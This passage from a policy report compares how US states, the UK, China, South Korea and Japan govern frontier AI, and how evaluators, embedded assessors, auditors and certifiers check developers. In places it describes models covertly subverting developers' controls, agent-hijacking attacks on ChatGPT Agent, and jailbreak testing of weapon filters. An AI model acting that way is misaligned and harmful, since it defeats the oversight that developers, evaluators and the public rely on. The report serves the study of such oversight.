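The total also depends on how a court counts violations, which none of the three statutes explains. If a company published a required report 30 days late, a court might find one violation or 30. New York's legislators set a daily penalty of $1,000 for failing to register, which suggests that they did not intend one for other breaches. The EU figure is also a maximum, and the Commission could fine a company far less. Still, the gap between the EU and state maximums is so wide that the states must rely mainly on the embarrassment of a lawsuit.

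On the five questions of accountability, the state laws clearly identify who owes the duty. Outsiders can easily check whether a company met its deadlines and published its documents, but how well they can check the rest depends on the company's framework. The public sees redacted documents, while the states receive confidential summaries and incident reports. The attorney general can bring a case, and a court decides it. Because violations have legal consequences, the laws are fully enforceable in the sense used here, but the penalties are small and none of the laws lets an official stop a release on safety grounds.

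### Utah's failed bill

According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the states' most ambitious proposals have failed, while the modest ones, which mirror what companies already do, have become law. Utah's HB 286 is an exception, a modest bill that failed. Republican state representative Doug Fiefia's bill would have required large developers to have a public safety plan and report incidents within 15 days, and it would have let whistleblowers sue. It would also have required a child protection plan for widely used chatbots. It defined large developers by the same computing and revenue thresholds as California.

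On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, which it considered "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter probably contributed, given that Republicans lead Utah's Senate. Fiefia, the bill's sponsor, still beat a sitting state senator in a primary that June, with 69.5% of the vote. Congress, meanwhile, was considering a bill that could displace state duties of this kind.

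### Putting "trust but verify" into practice

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that California's law holds companies to their commitments but offers no systematic way to check compliance, so the state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law's text supports this criticism, since it gives the Office of Emergency Services reports to review but no power to inspect a company or test a model. SB 53 does require companies to keep unredacted copies of their published documents for five years, so the evidence should still exist if a case reaches court.

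Singer and colleagues accept that California needs to get better at evaluating models and make sure it learns enough about serious incidents. They identify early choices that could shape the system for years, including which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how to sort incident reports. Each choice involves a trade-off. A developer with a more efficient training method might build a dangerous model below the 10^26-operation threshold, but a lower threshold would bring in companies with less money for compliance. If officials require reports of every near miss, they may overlook an important one. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI.

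Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that two California laws, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, regulate AI auditors but do not require developers to hire one. The recommendations he published on 18 November go much further. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set baseline standards itself and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order the emergency shutdown of a model and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

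These are only recommendations, but the first would change SB 53's central mechanism. If the state wrote the baseline, Firm B could no longer rely on the word "appropriate" to defend itself. Officials would have to choose tests and pass marks that stayed useful as models improved. Anthropic has already stopped using fixed tests for its own models, and state legislatures usually revise their rules more slowly than companies do.

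## How do the United Kingdom, China, South Korea and Japan divide the work?

These four countries divide the tasks of writing, checking, judging and penalizing differently from the EU and the American states. The United Kingdom has some of the world's best testers, but they have no legal power over developers. Chinese regulators can block a release, though their binding rules mostly concern the content a model produces. South Korea's AI statute has small fines, and Japan's has none.

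### United Kingdom

In July 2024 the UK's new Labour government promised to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models" in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for legislation. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*, an opinion piece, recalls that ministers were expected to have a draft bill ready by the end of that year. Twenty months after the speech, they had published neither a bill nor a consultation. The 2026 speech did not mention an AI bill and instead announced a "Regulating for Growth Bill", according to Glitch's *AI*, a campaign group's briefing.

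Britain has no statute on frontier AI. Its data protection, competition and communications regulators apply existing law in their own fields, and the AI Security Institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The state does the checking, which is the most technical of the four tasks, but only with the developer's consent. The developer writes its own safety rules, and no official has the power to decide that it has broken them.

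The developer's consent may not be enough to secure access to a model. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing frontier models. In October 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute had resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A British law requiring access would help if a company refused, but would help less if Washington had forbidden the company to agree.

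Two parliamentary committees called for legislation that autumn. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, asked for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator with strong sanctions in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September. It found the law "patchy and confused", and objected that developers can pass liability to the businesses that use their models, even though those businesses are often less able to spot a danger. Most of its evidence concerned discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions, so much of the bill it wants would have little to do with catastrophic risk. But the committee would also prohibit the development of very powerful systems, such as artificial superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

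The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) followed on 18 November and dealt directly with frontier models. It identified ten gaps, including the lack of legal powers to access a model, verify a company's safety claims, require incident reports or stop a release. The committee wants ministers to decide which risks are acceptable, the institute to supply the technical evidence and a separate regulator to enforce the result. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the regulator could pause high-risk training and prohibit deployment. Keeping it separate from the institute seems wise, because companies may show less to testers who can also punish them.

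The government has not accepted either committee's central proposal. The Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that, in its reply to the human rights committee, the government said it would keep the law under review but made no commitment to an AI bill, a statutory oversight body or a legal footing for the institute. The government's bill closest to AI legislation is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now before the House of Lords. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) promised to consider how that bill could better protect essential services and announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents.

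In a speech the same day, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, replied that the package contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, she added that a duty to report incidents might fall only on the operators of essential services. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital, but not the agent's developer, would then have to report the attack.

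Prime Minister Andy Burnham went further in his warnings on 30 November, but chose diplomacy over domestic law. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four "guardrails" for international agreement:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
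- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third would fill gaps that the business committee identified. Burnham hopes that the G20 countries will sign them as a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027, near the end of Britain's presidency. Until then, he is asking companies to be transparent. The plan needs American support, but the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

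Britain has a respectable argument for waiting. As the business committee acknowledges, American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models outside Britain's jurisdiction, and a company that disliked a British rule could release its model elsewhere first. But Britain could follow the EU and regulate any company that releases a model in its market, though its smaller market would give it less leverage. Controlling training abroad would be harder, although Google DeepMind is based in London.

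Alex Sobel, a backbencher who chairs the human rights committee, introduced a bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence. The bill would define this as a system capable of seriously damaging the UK's security. It was due for its second reading on 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described the bill as unlikely to progress much further because it had no government backing.

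### China

China already requires an official check before release, which neither British committee has obtained. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to register a public service with the authorities and pass a security assessment if the service could influence opinion or mobilise people. The provider must show that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects individual rights and is adequately transparent and reliable.

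A separate set of rules, in force since September 2025, requires labels on AI-generated content, some visible to users and some embedded in the file. Under the Interim Measures, regulators can warn a provider, criticise it publicly, order it to correct a fault and, if it refuses or the case is serious, suspend the service. China's cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws also allow fines.

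These rules give the state all four tasks, but they do not require testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. They also cover only services offered to the public in China, so a company that used a dangerous model internally, or lost control of it before release, would fall outside the Interim Measures.

Chinese officials take catastrophic risk seriously. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee and the state's computer emergency team updated that September, names weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control as risks. But the framework and the accompanying instructions on how providers should prepare for emergencies are only guidance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's measures "primarily target content-level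 and security-related harms rather than catastrophic risk prevention".

| Chinese instrument | Status | Reaches catastrophic risk? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, 2023 | Binding | Not specifically | Warning, correction order or suspension; fines under other laws |
| Labelling rules, 2025 | Binding | No | Under existing laws |
| Security standard for generative AI, 2025 | Recommended | Not its focus | None of its own |
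| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 and 2025 | Guidance | Yes | None |
| Companies' AI Safety Commitments, 2024 and 2025 | Voluntary | In general terms | None |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework, 2025 | Voluntary | Yes, with thresholds | None |

Although the standard is only recommended, it influences companies because it turns the Interim Measures' broad goals into assessment criteria covering 31 categories of risk. A company that ignored it would need another way to satisfy the regulator.

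Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed the first AI Safety Commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release and test them throughout their use. The July 2025 version, which five more companies signed, added a promise to assess the abuse of AI in "frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues think this may refer to catastrophic misuse. The framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote with the social enterprise Concordia AI is much more specific. It sets "yellow lines", beyond which models need extra protection, and "red lines", which can halt development or release, with thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. The framework is meant as a model for companies, but they are not required to adopt it.

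Companies have published little to show that they keep these promises. Concordia AI found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models' ability to self-replicate and carry out cyberattacks but did not release the findings. None of the three Chinese companies that joined the Seoul commitments, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, had published the safety framework it promised.

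Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators require evaluations for catastrophic risk and make frontier developers maintain safety frameworks. China could add these evaluations to its existing assessment instead of creating a new approval system. The state can also respond quickly to dangers. When an AI agent called OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies because they worried about data security.

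Speed does not ensure accountability, however. A legal analysis cited by Zhang and colleagues notes that the Chinese government is at once policymaker, investor, supplier, customer and regulator. An agency in that position may hesitate to stop a model that the state is funding. A public rule on catastrophic risk would give outsiders a standard for judging the agency's decisions, but they would still depend on the agency to explain them.

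### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and, unlike China's binding rules, includes safety duties specifically for frontier models. A covered developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents and report the results to the science ministry. The Act also covers labels for AI-generated content and "high-impact" uses in fields such as energy, transport and finance.

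The Act's implementing decree applies the safety duties to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same figure as in California, and also considers other indicators. When the law took effect, officials believed that no model in the world met the criteria, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Developers have released much more capable models in the more than ten months since. Officials also called the frontier duties a world first, which is hard to accept because the EU and California already had such duties in force.

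The Korean penalties are small. If a developer neglects its safety duties, the ministry first orders it to correct the problem, and can fine it only if it ignores the order. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,300), which a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in every 32 seconds. A corrective order may still matter to a company that wants to stay on good terms with the government, but the fine adds almost no further incentive to comply.

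Even these penalties are on hold. The government promised a grace period of at least one year, during which it would give advice but not investigate or impose sanctions. It can extend the period if international standards or market conditions change. As of 4 December 2026, the duties were law, but a developer that neglected them faced no official consequence.

Korea has at least made foreign developers easier to reach. A foreign company must appoint a local representative if it has global revenue of 1 trillion won or more, Korean revenue of 10 billion won or more, or an average of a million or more daily users in the country. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google met these criteria in January. Cho (2026), in *Could you be fined for AI content?*, adds that the law applies to foreign providers with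 users in Korea but does not punish those users.

The Act also provides a legal basis for a national AI Safety Institute, which Britain's better-known institute lacks. Alongside the Act, the government announced national ethics principles in August 2026, with three core values and seven guidelines. Experts told Lee (2026, *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*) that the principles were closer to a declaration of values than to enforceable rules. The government plans to add self-assessment checklists for organisations in each sector.

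### Japan

Japan chose a lighter law than South Korea's. In May 2025, parliament passed an act to promote the development and use of AI, and it took full effect that September. The act set up an AI Strategy Headquarters under the prime minister to prepare a national plan, and left detailed advice to non-binding government guidelines.

Companies that develop or use AI must cooperate with the government's measures, but the act sets no fine for refusing. It has no computing threshold and does not require developers to publish a safety framework or seek approval for a model. When AI harms people's rights, the government can study the case, offer guidance and advice, and share what it learns. Existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright, still apply with their own penalties.

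If the Japanese government concluded that a developer had released a model with weak protection against misuse, it could publicize its concerns and advise the company to strengthen the safeguards. A company with many Japanese customers might comply to protect its reputation, but one with few could ignore the advice, and officials could take no further action under the act.

The case for this approach is that companies may speak more freely to officials who cannot fine them. It works best with firms that value the government's goodwill. Developers that see a large advantage in releasing first most need a regulator, but they would have less reason to listen.

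### Comparing the four

On the accountability test, South Korea most clearly identifies who owes a duty on frontier safety, while Britain relies on developers' promises. South Korea's duties are broad, so officials may struggle to check compliance, whereas China's content rules set detailed criteria. Companies share evidence with outsiders in all four countries, but in Britain and Japan this depends largely on their cooperation. Chinese and South Korean regulators can decide whether a company has broken their binding rules. Only South Korea has a legal penalty specific to catastrophic risk, though it is very small and is suspended.

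| Country | Who writes? | Who checks? | Who judges? | Who can sanction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Developers | AI Security Institute, by consent | Nobody with binding authority | Nobody, except under general law |
| China: content | State | Regulators, before and after release | Regulators | Regulators |
| China: catastrophic risk | State advisers, research bodies and companies | Mainly companies | Nobody under a specific binding rule | Nobody under a specific binding rule |
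| South Korea | Parliament and science ministry | Developers, who report to the ministry | Science ministry | Science ministry, after the grace period |
| Japan | Parliament and ministries, in general terms | Government, with companies' cooperation | Government, without a binding verdict | Nobody under the AI act; publicity is possible |

The table shows legal powers, which are a poor guide to how companies behave. There could be no fines because every company complied or because nobody checked. A Korean official with no power to investigate might still persuade a developer to delay a release. A Chinese regulator that can suspend a service might never do so over a weapons risk.

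The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) has the same problem on a larger scale. It assessed 24 countries against 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Most did relatively well on institutions and worse on testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and public documents can show that a reporting system exists but not whether companies use it honestly. The report warns against treating the results as a ranking. Its contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, which have an interest in how governments regulate AI.

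A fairer comparison would require data on how often officials examined a frontier model, what they found and whether the developer changed its plans. Formal enforcement in Korea cannot produce any of this data before 22 January 2027, and possibly later if the ministry extends the grace period.

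## Who checks developers' claims, and who checks the checkers?

Most of the evidence about a frontier model's safety comes from the company that built it. Outsiders can check that evidence through evaluations, audits and certification. An evaluation measures what a model can do or how it behaves. An audit compares a company's conduct with a stated requirement. Certification is a formal statement that a company or product meets a standard, and customers or courts may rely on that statement. The White House Accord lets a company keep its promise of outside scrutiny by using either an auditor or an evaluator, although the two do different jobs.

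### What each check can show

Evaluators can run some tests by sending the model prompts, as a customer would, but other tests require more access. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI also supplied a version without guardrails, the model's raw chain of thought (the text it generates while working towards an answer) and answers to a questionnaire about risk. Evaluators can use the version without guardrails to find out what an attacker could obtain by bypassing the guardrails, and the chain of thought to detect cheating on a task.

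An evaluation result applies only to the kind of test the evaluator ran. Suppose an evaluator attacks a model's biological-weapon filters 300 times, using a range of known techniques, and every attack fails. If one attack in 100 worked, the chance of 300 independent failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The evaluator can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of such attacks succeed. But several in a thousand could still succeed, and the test doesn't measure how well the filters resist techniques the evaluator didn't try.

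Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to make sure that results apply much beyond the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, adds that tests become less accurate as they move from single models to groups of interacting agents, because more things can vary. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes such tests as "additional evidence" for a developer's claims, which seems about right.

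An auditor needs access to the company. If a developer's framework promises ten working days of outside testing before each release, the auditor needs dated records and perhaps interviews with the staff who approved the release. The auditor can then determine whether the company kept its promise during a given period. Even if it did, the model could still be dangerous, because ten days of testing may be too few.

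A certificate shows that a company met a published standard when the certifier last checked. The certifier needs the same evidence as an auditor and must also notice when a certificate goes out of date, since developers change their models often. A certificate has legal force only if a law or contract recognises it.

### Testers who work by agreement

METR and Apollo Research are the best-known private evaluators. METR's work includes measuring the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and Apollo studies whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions. Both depend on developers for access to unreleased models, and access can come with conditions. For the June evaluation, METR disclosed that it had signed a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of its post. Readers knew about the condition but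 could not know whether METR would have written something different without it.

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are state testing institutes that do not rely on developers for income, but they too need a developer's consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what they can achieve when a company cooperates. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. The testers first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but when they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, the full attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

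The ChatGPT Agent case is a good argument for giving testers time, since a team that stopped at its first conclusion would have reported that the flaws were harmless. But it is OpenAI's own account of a successful collaboration, and companies have less reason to publicise collaborations that go badly.

### The pledge to embed evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies. An embedded evaluator works on site with access to internal systems and staff, and can look for problems that would never appear in a test of the finished model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

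According to people familiar with the negotiations cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, however, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication as of 5 October because they feared that findings would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic's position had reportedly softened by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. The companies also worried that an evaluator might carry secrets to a rival, and one proposal would have barred evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

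The fear of leaks is reasonable, but details of how a company trains a model can be both a valuable secret and the best evidence of the model's risks. Any confidentiality rule therefore affects what the public can learn about safety.

Anthropic announced its first arrangements on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge publicly without revealing what they cover.

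METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing.

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed; evaluator can publicly challenge redactions |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to level 2 |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit at level 1, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The term "independent evaluator" therefore covers both an organisation that can publish against Anthropic's wishes and one that cannot.

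*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) was the first test of METR's new rights. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

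This was better than the June arrangement, because Anthropic had no right to approve METR's conclusions and readers could see how much was missing. But readers still had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, which is a serious problem because, as METR acknowledged, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second evaluator with the same access could test METR's interpretation without exposing the evidence to Anthropic's competitors.

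Faculty, the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named, raises a different problem because it belongs to Accenture, an Anthropic business partner. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Faculty directly and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since their December 2025 partnership. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it could still lose a valuable partner over a critical report. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding, which would remove the fee but leave Anthropic in control of access.

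### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors, each with a separate task.

| Assessor | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | Analyse the internal workings of models during training | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
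| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) | Narrower than the assessment METR proposed |
| Transluce | Review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI linked the programme to the Accord's requirement for independent assessment.

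Apollo Research has the most detailed terms. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a plan to examine OpenAI's training, evaluations and internal use, and to find out whether the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also say publicly what it could not check.

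Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. If the logs Apollo can see do not cover that weekend, Apollo must ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account before publishing it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it cannot publish the account.

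If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches the assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people. That helps an assessor who already knows whom to ask, but not a worried employee who wants to raise a problem discreetly.

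Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but added that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He quotes three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, who also saw the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. OpenAI answered that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

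The critics are right that the pilots don't provide the promised employee-like access, since an employee can usually read internal messages and talk to colleagues without asking permission. OpenAI has a better case under the Accord, which asks only for an independent assessment of whether controls work. The pilots could also produce important findings within their limits. For example, Apollo asks whether models have tried to subvert controls during internal use, which no outsider could determine from a released product.

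Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. thezvi cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Declining may be evidence of independence, but a company that might later sell to OpenAI would have a reason not to embarrass it. OpenAI's protocols provide for conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, but these are OpenAI's own rules, and it chose the assessors.

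### The rules missing from the Accord

Other signatories of the Accord, who do not have to publish their audits, have even less guidance. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the agreement does not define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could claim to have kept the promise whether it hired a team of specialists for six months or hired a consultant for a week to review controls the consultant had designed.

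Desai would require minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, defined criteria and a separate review of the assessor's work. Assessors would have to report what they examined and what they left out, so that customers do not mistake a narrow finding for a general endorsement. She accepts that conventional auditors and technical evaluators have different skills and that neither is automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

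Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, as her article discloses. Another auditor makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. Both have a commercial interest in rules that favour established firms. Strict accreditation could exclude small research groups that understand frontier models better than most accountants do. Despite these commercial interests, anyone can confirm the central objection by reading the Accord.

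### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed proposal for filling these gaps. It defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Such an audit combines the work of an evaluator and an auditor, and covers deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, the security of models and data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI.

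Some researchers want auditors to examine the whole company, because an evaluation of the model alone would miss several dangers. A model can cause harm before its release, thieves can steal its weights, and executives can ignore a correct test result.

Because audits differ in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence a result deserves. AAL-1 matches best practice at the time of writing, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At this level, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, the near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors have more access to private information, rely less on the company's statements and take a broader view of its risks. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the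 company.

A dishonest developer could give an auditor a less capable model than the one its own researchers use, and an auditor who only sends prompts might never notice. To detect the switch, the auditor would need a way to confirm which model was running on the company's computers. Technical problems like this would have to be solved before the highest levels became practical.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire. A conclusion could become misleading within days if the company changed the model or the software around it, so each report should state the conditions under which it remains valid. Auditors would periodically review things that change slowly, such as governance, return after a major release or incident, and monitor the rest automatically.

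The paper proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. This non-profit body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve the body's standards. Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when moving to or from the industry. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to seek out a lenient auditor. An audited company's board and executives would receive full reports, as would regulators in some cases, while the public might receive only a summary.

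The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. A field experiment in India supports this, as pollution auditors reported more accurately under a system that weakened the factories' influence over them.

The proposal's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the AI Underwriting Company, who could gain work or influence if auditing expanded, but their involvement also brought in people who have tried to examine frontier developers. The most useful feature for an outsider is a modest one, a published level that would make it harder for a company to present a week of prompting as a full audit.

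### What California and Illinois require

California's two auditor laws of September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, do not require developers to get an audit. AB 1405 provides for a registry where buyers can find auditors, but the value of a listing depends on the conditions for joining and on the state's willingness to remove auditors who break the rules.

Illinois's yearly audits, which begin in 2028, will make outside scrutiny a legal duty rather than something a developer can withdraw. But each developer will hire its own auditor, so it could choose one who asks easier questions. Auditors' competence and independence will matter more once every large developer needs an audit, because the few experienced evaluators may not be able to do them all.

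The auditor will also need something definite to compare the company's conduct with, because a company that makes only vague promises could get a clean report every year. If the client were like Firm B, the hypothetical developer that promised only "appropriate" testing, the auditor would have to decide what was appropriate and defend that judgement to the company paying for the audit.

Utah lawmakers are also discussing whether to make audits mandatory and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their auditors (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, who leads a technology industry association, replied that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure, and suggested using international standards. He is right that the criteria should come first, though his members might prefer a standard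 they already meet. If a state required audits before setting the criteria, auditors and their clients would be left to set them.

On the accountability test, a developer that promised access has a moral duty to provide it, or a contractual duty if it signed an agreement. Illinois adds a statutory duty from 2028. Outsiders can check the terms of access more easily than the quality of an assessment. The company keeps some control over the evidence because evaluators are allowed to publish much less than they see. Evaluators can judge a company's risks but have no authority to stop a release. They rely mainly on public criticism, whereas the Illinois attorney general can sue a developer for breaking state law.

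### Dean Ball's licensed certifiers

A government could instead reward developers for accepting outside scrutiny. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that government license private certifiers and that developers who pass their checks gain protection from some lawsuits. His argument rests on four premises:

1. A single government regulator would adapt too slowly to frontier AI, while competing private bodies could experiment with better methods.
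2. Without new legislation, tort law, which lets injured people sue for damages, will govern much of frontier AI in the United States by default.
3. Tort law is a poor way to deal with harm that a developer's customers cause by misusing a model.
4. Developers will accept a higher standard of care in exchange for protection from such claims.

Ball defends the third premise by comparing AI with other technologies on which much of the economy depends. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company, but a developer of general-purpose AI could face claims over almost any human activity, because it is hard to say which uses of intelligence are unforeseeable. Judges and juries without technical expertise would write the first standards, in whatever order cases reached them. Lawyers would also tend to pursue the richest company involved, even if another was more to blame.

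The comparison with telephones is weaker than it looks, because an AI developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and monitor how customers use it, while a telephone company cannot easily prevent a caller from lying. Ball lists both kinds of precaution among the tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. That makes the developer a more natural target for a negligence claim than a telephone company. His worry that courts lack expertise is still reasonable, and an agreed technical standard would help them.

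The fourth premise depends on how much developers fear being sued. If courts seldom held them responsible for their customers' misuse, protection from liability would be worth little and few would volunteer for certification. Ball hopes that a certificate would also attract corporate customers, especially in regulated industries.

Under the proposal, a legislature would create a commission of officials and outside experts to license certifiers that are technically competent and independent of industry. Each certifier would publish safety and security standards and audit its clients once a year. A developer could choose among certifiers or decline to join. A certified developer would be immune from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The certifier could withdraw this protection from a developer that broke the standards,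 and the commission could revoke the licence of a negligent certifier.

*Would certifiers compete to be lenient?* Developers would have a reason to choose an undemanding certifier. Ball argues that careful developers would avoid one with a reputation for laxity, because if the commission revoked its licence, all its clients would lose their protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. He also suggests limits on the proportion of a certifier's staff who come from industry, and rules requiring them to sell their financial interests in developers.

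The threat of revocation deters a developer from choosing a lenient certifier only if the developer thinks revocation is likely enough. Suppose a lenient certifier would save a developer $30 million a year, and losing protection would cost it $400 million. If the developer puts the yearly chance of revocation at 5%, its expected loss is $20 million, so the lenient certifier is $10 million cheaper. At 10%, the expected loss would be $40 million, and a stricter certifier would be the better choice.

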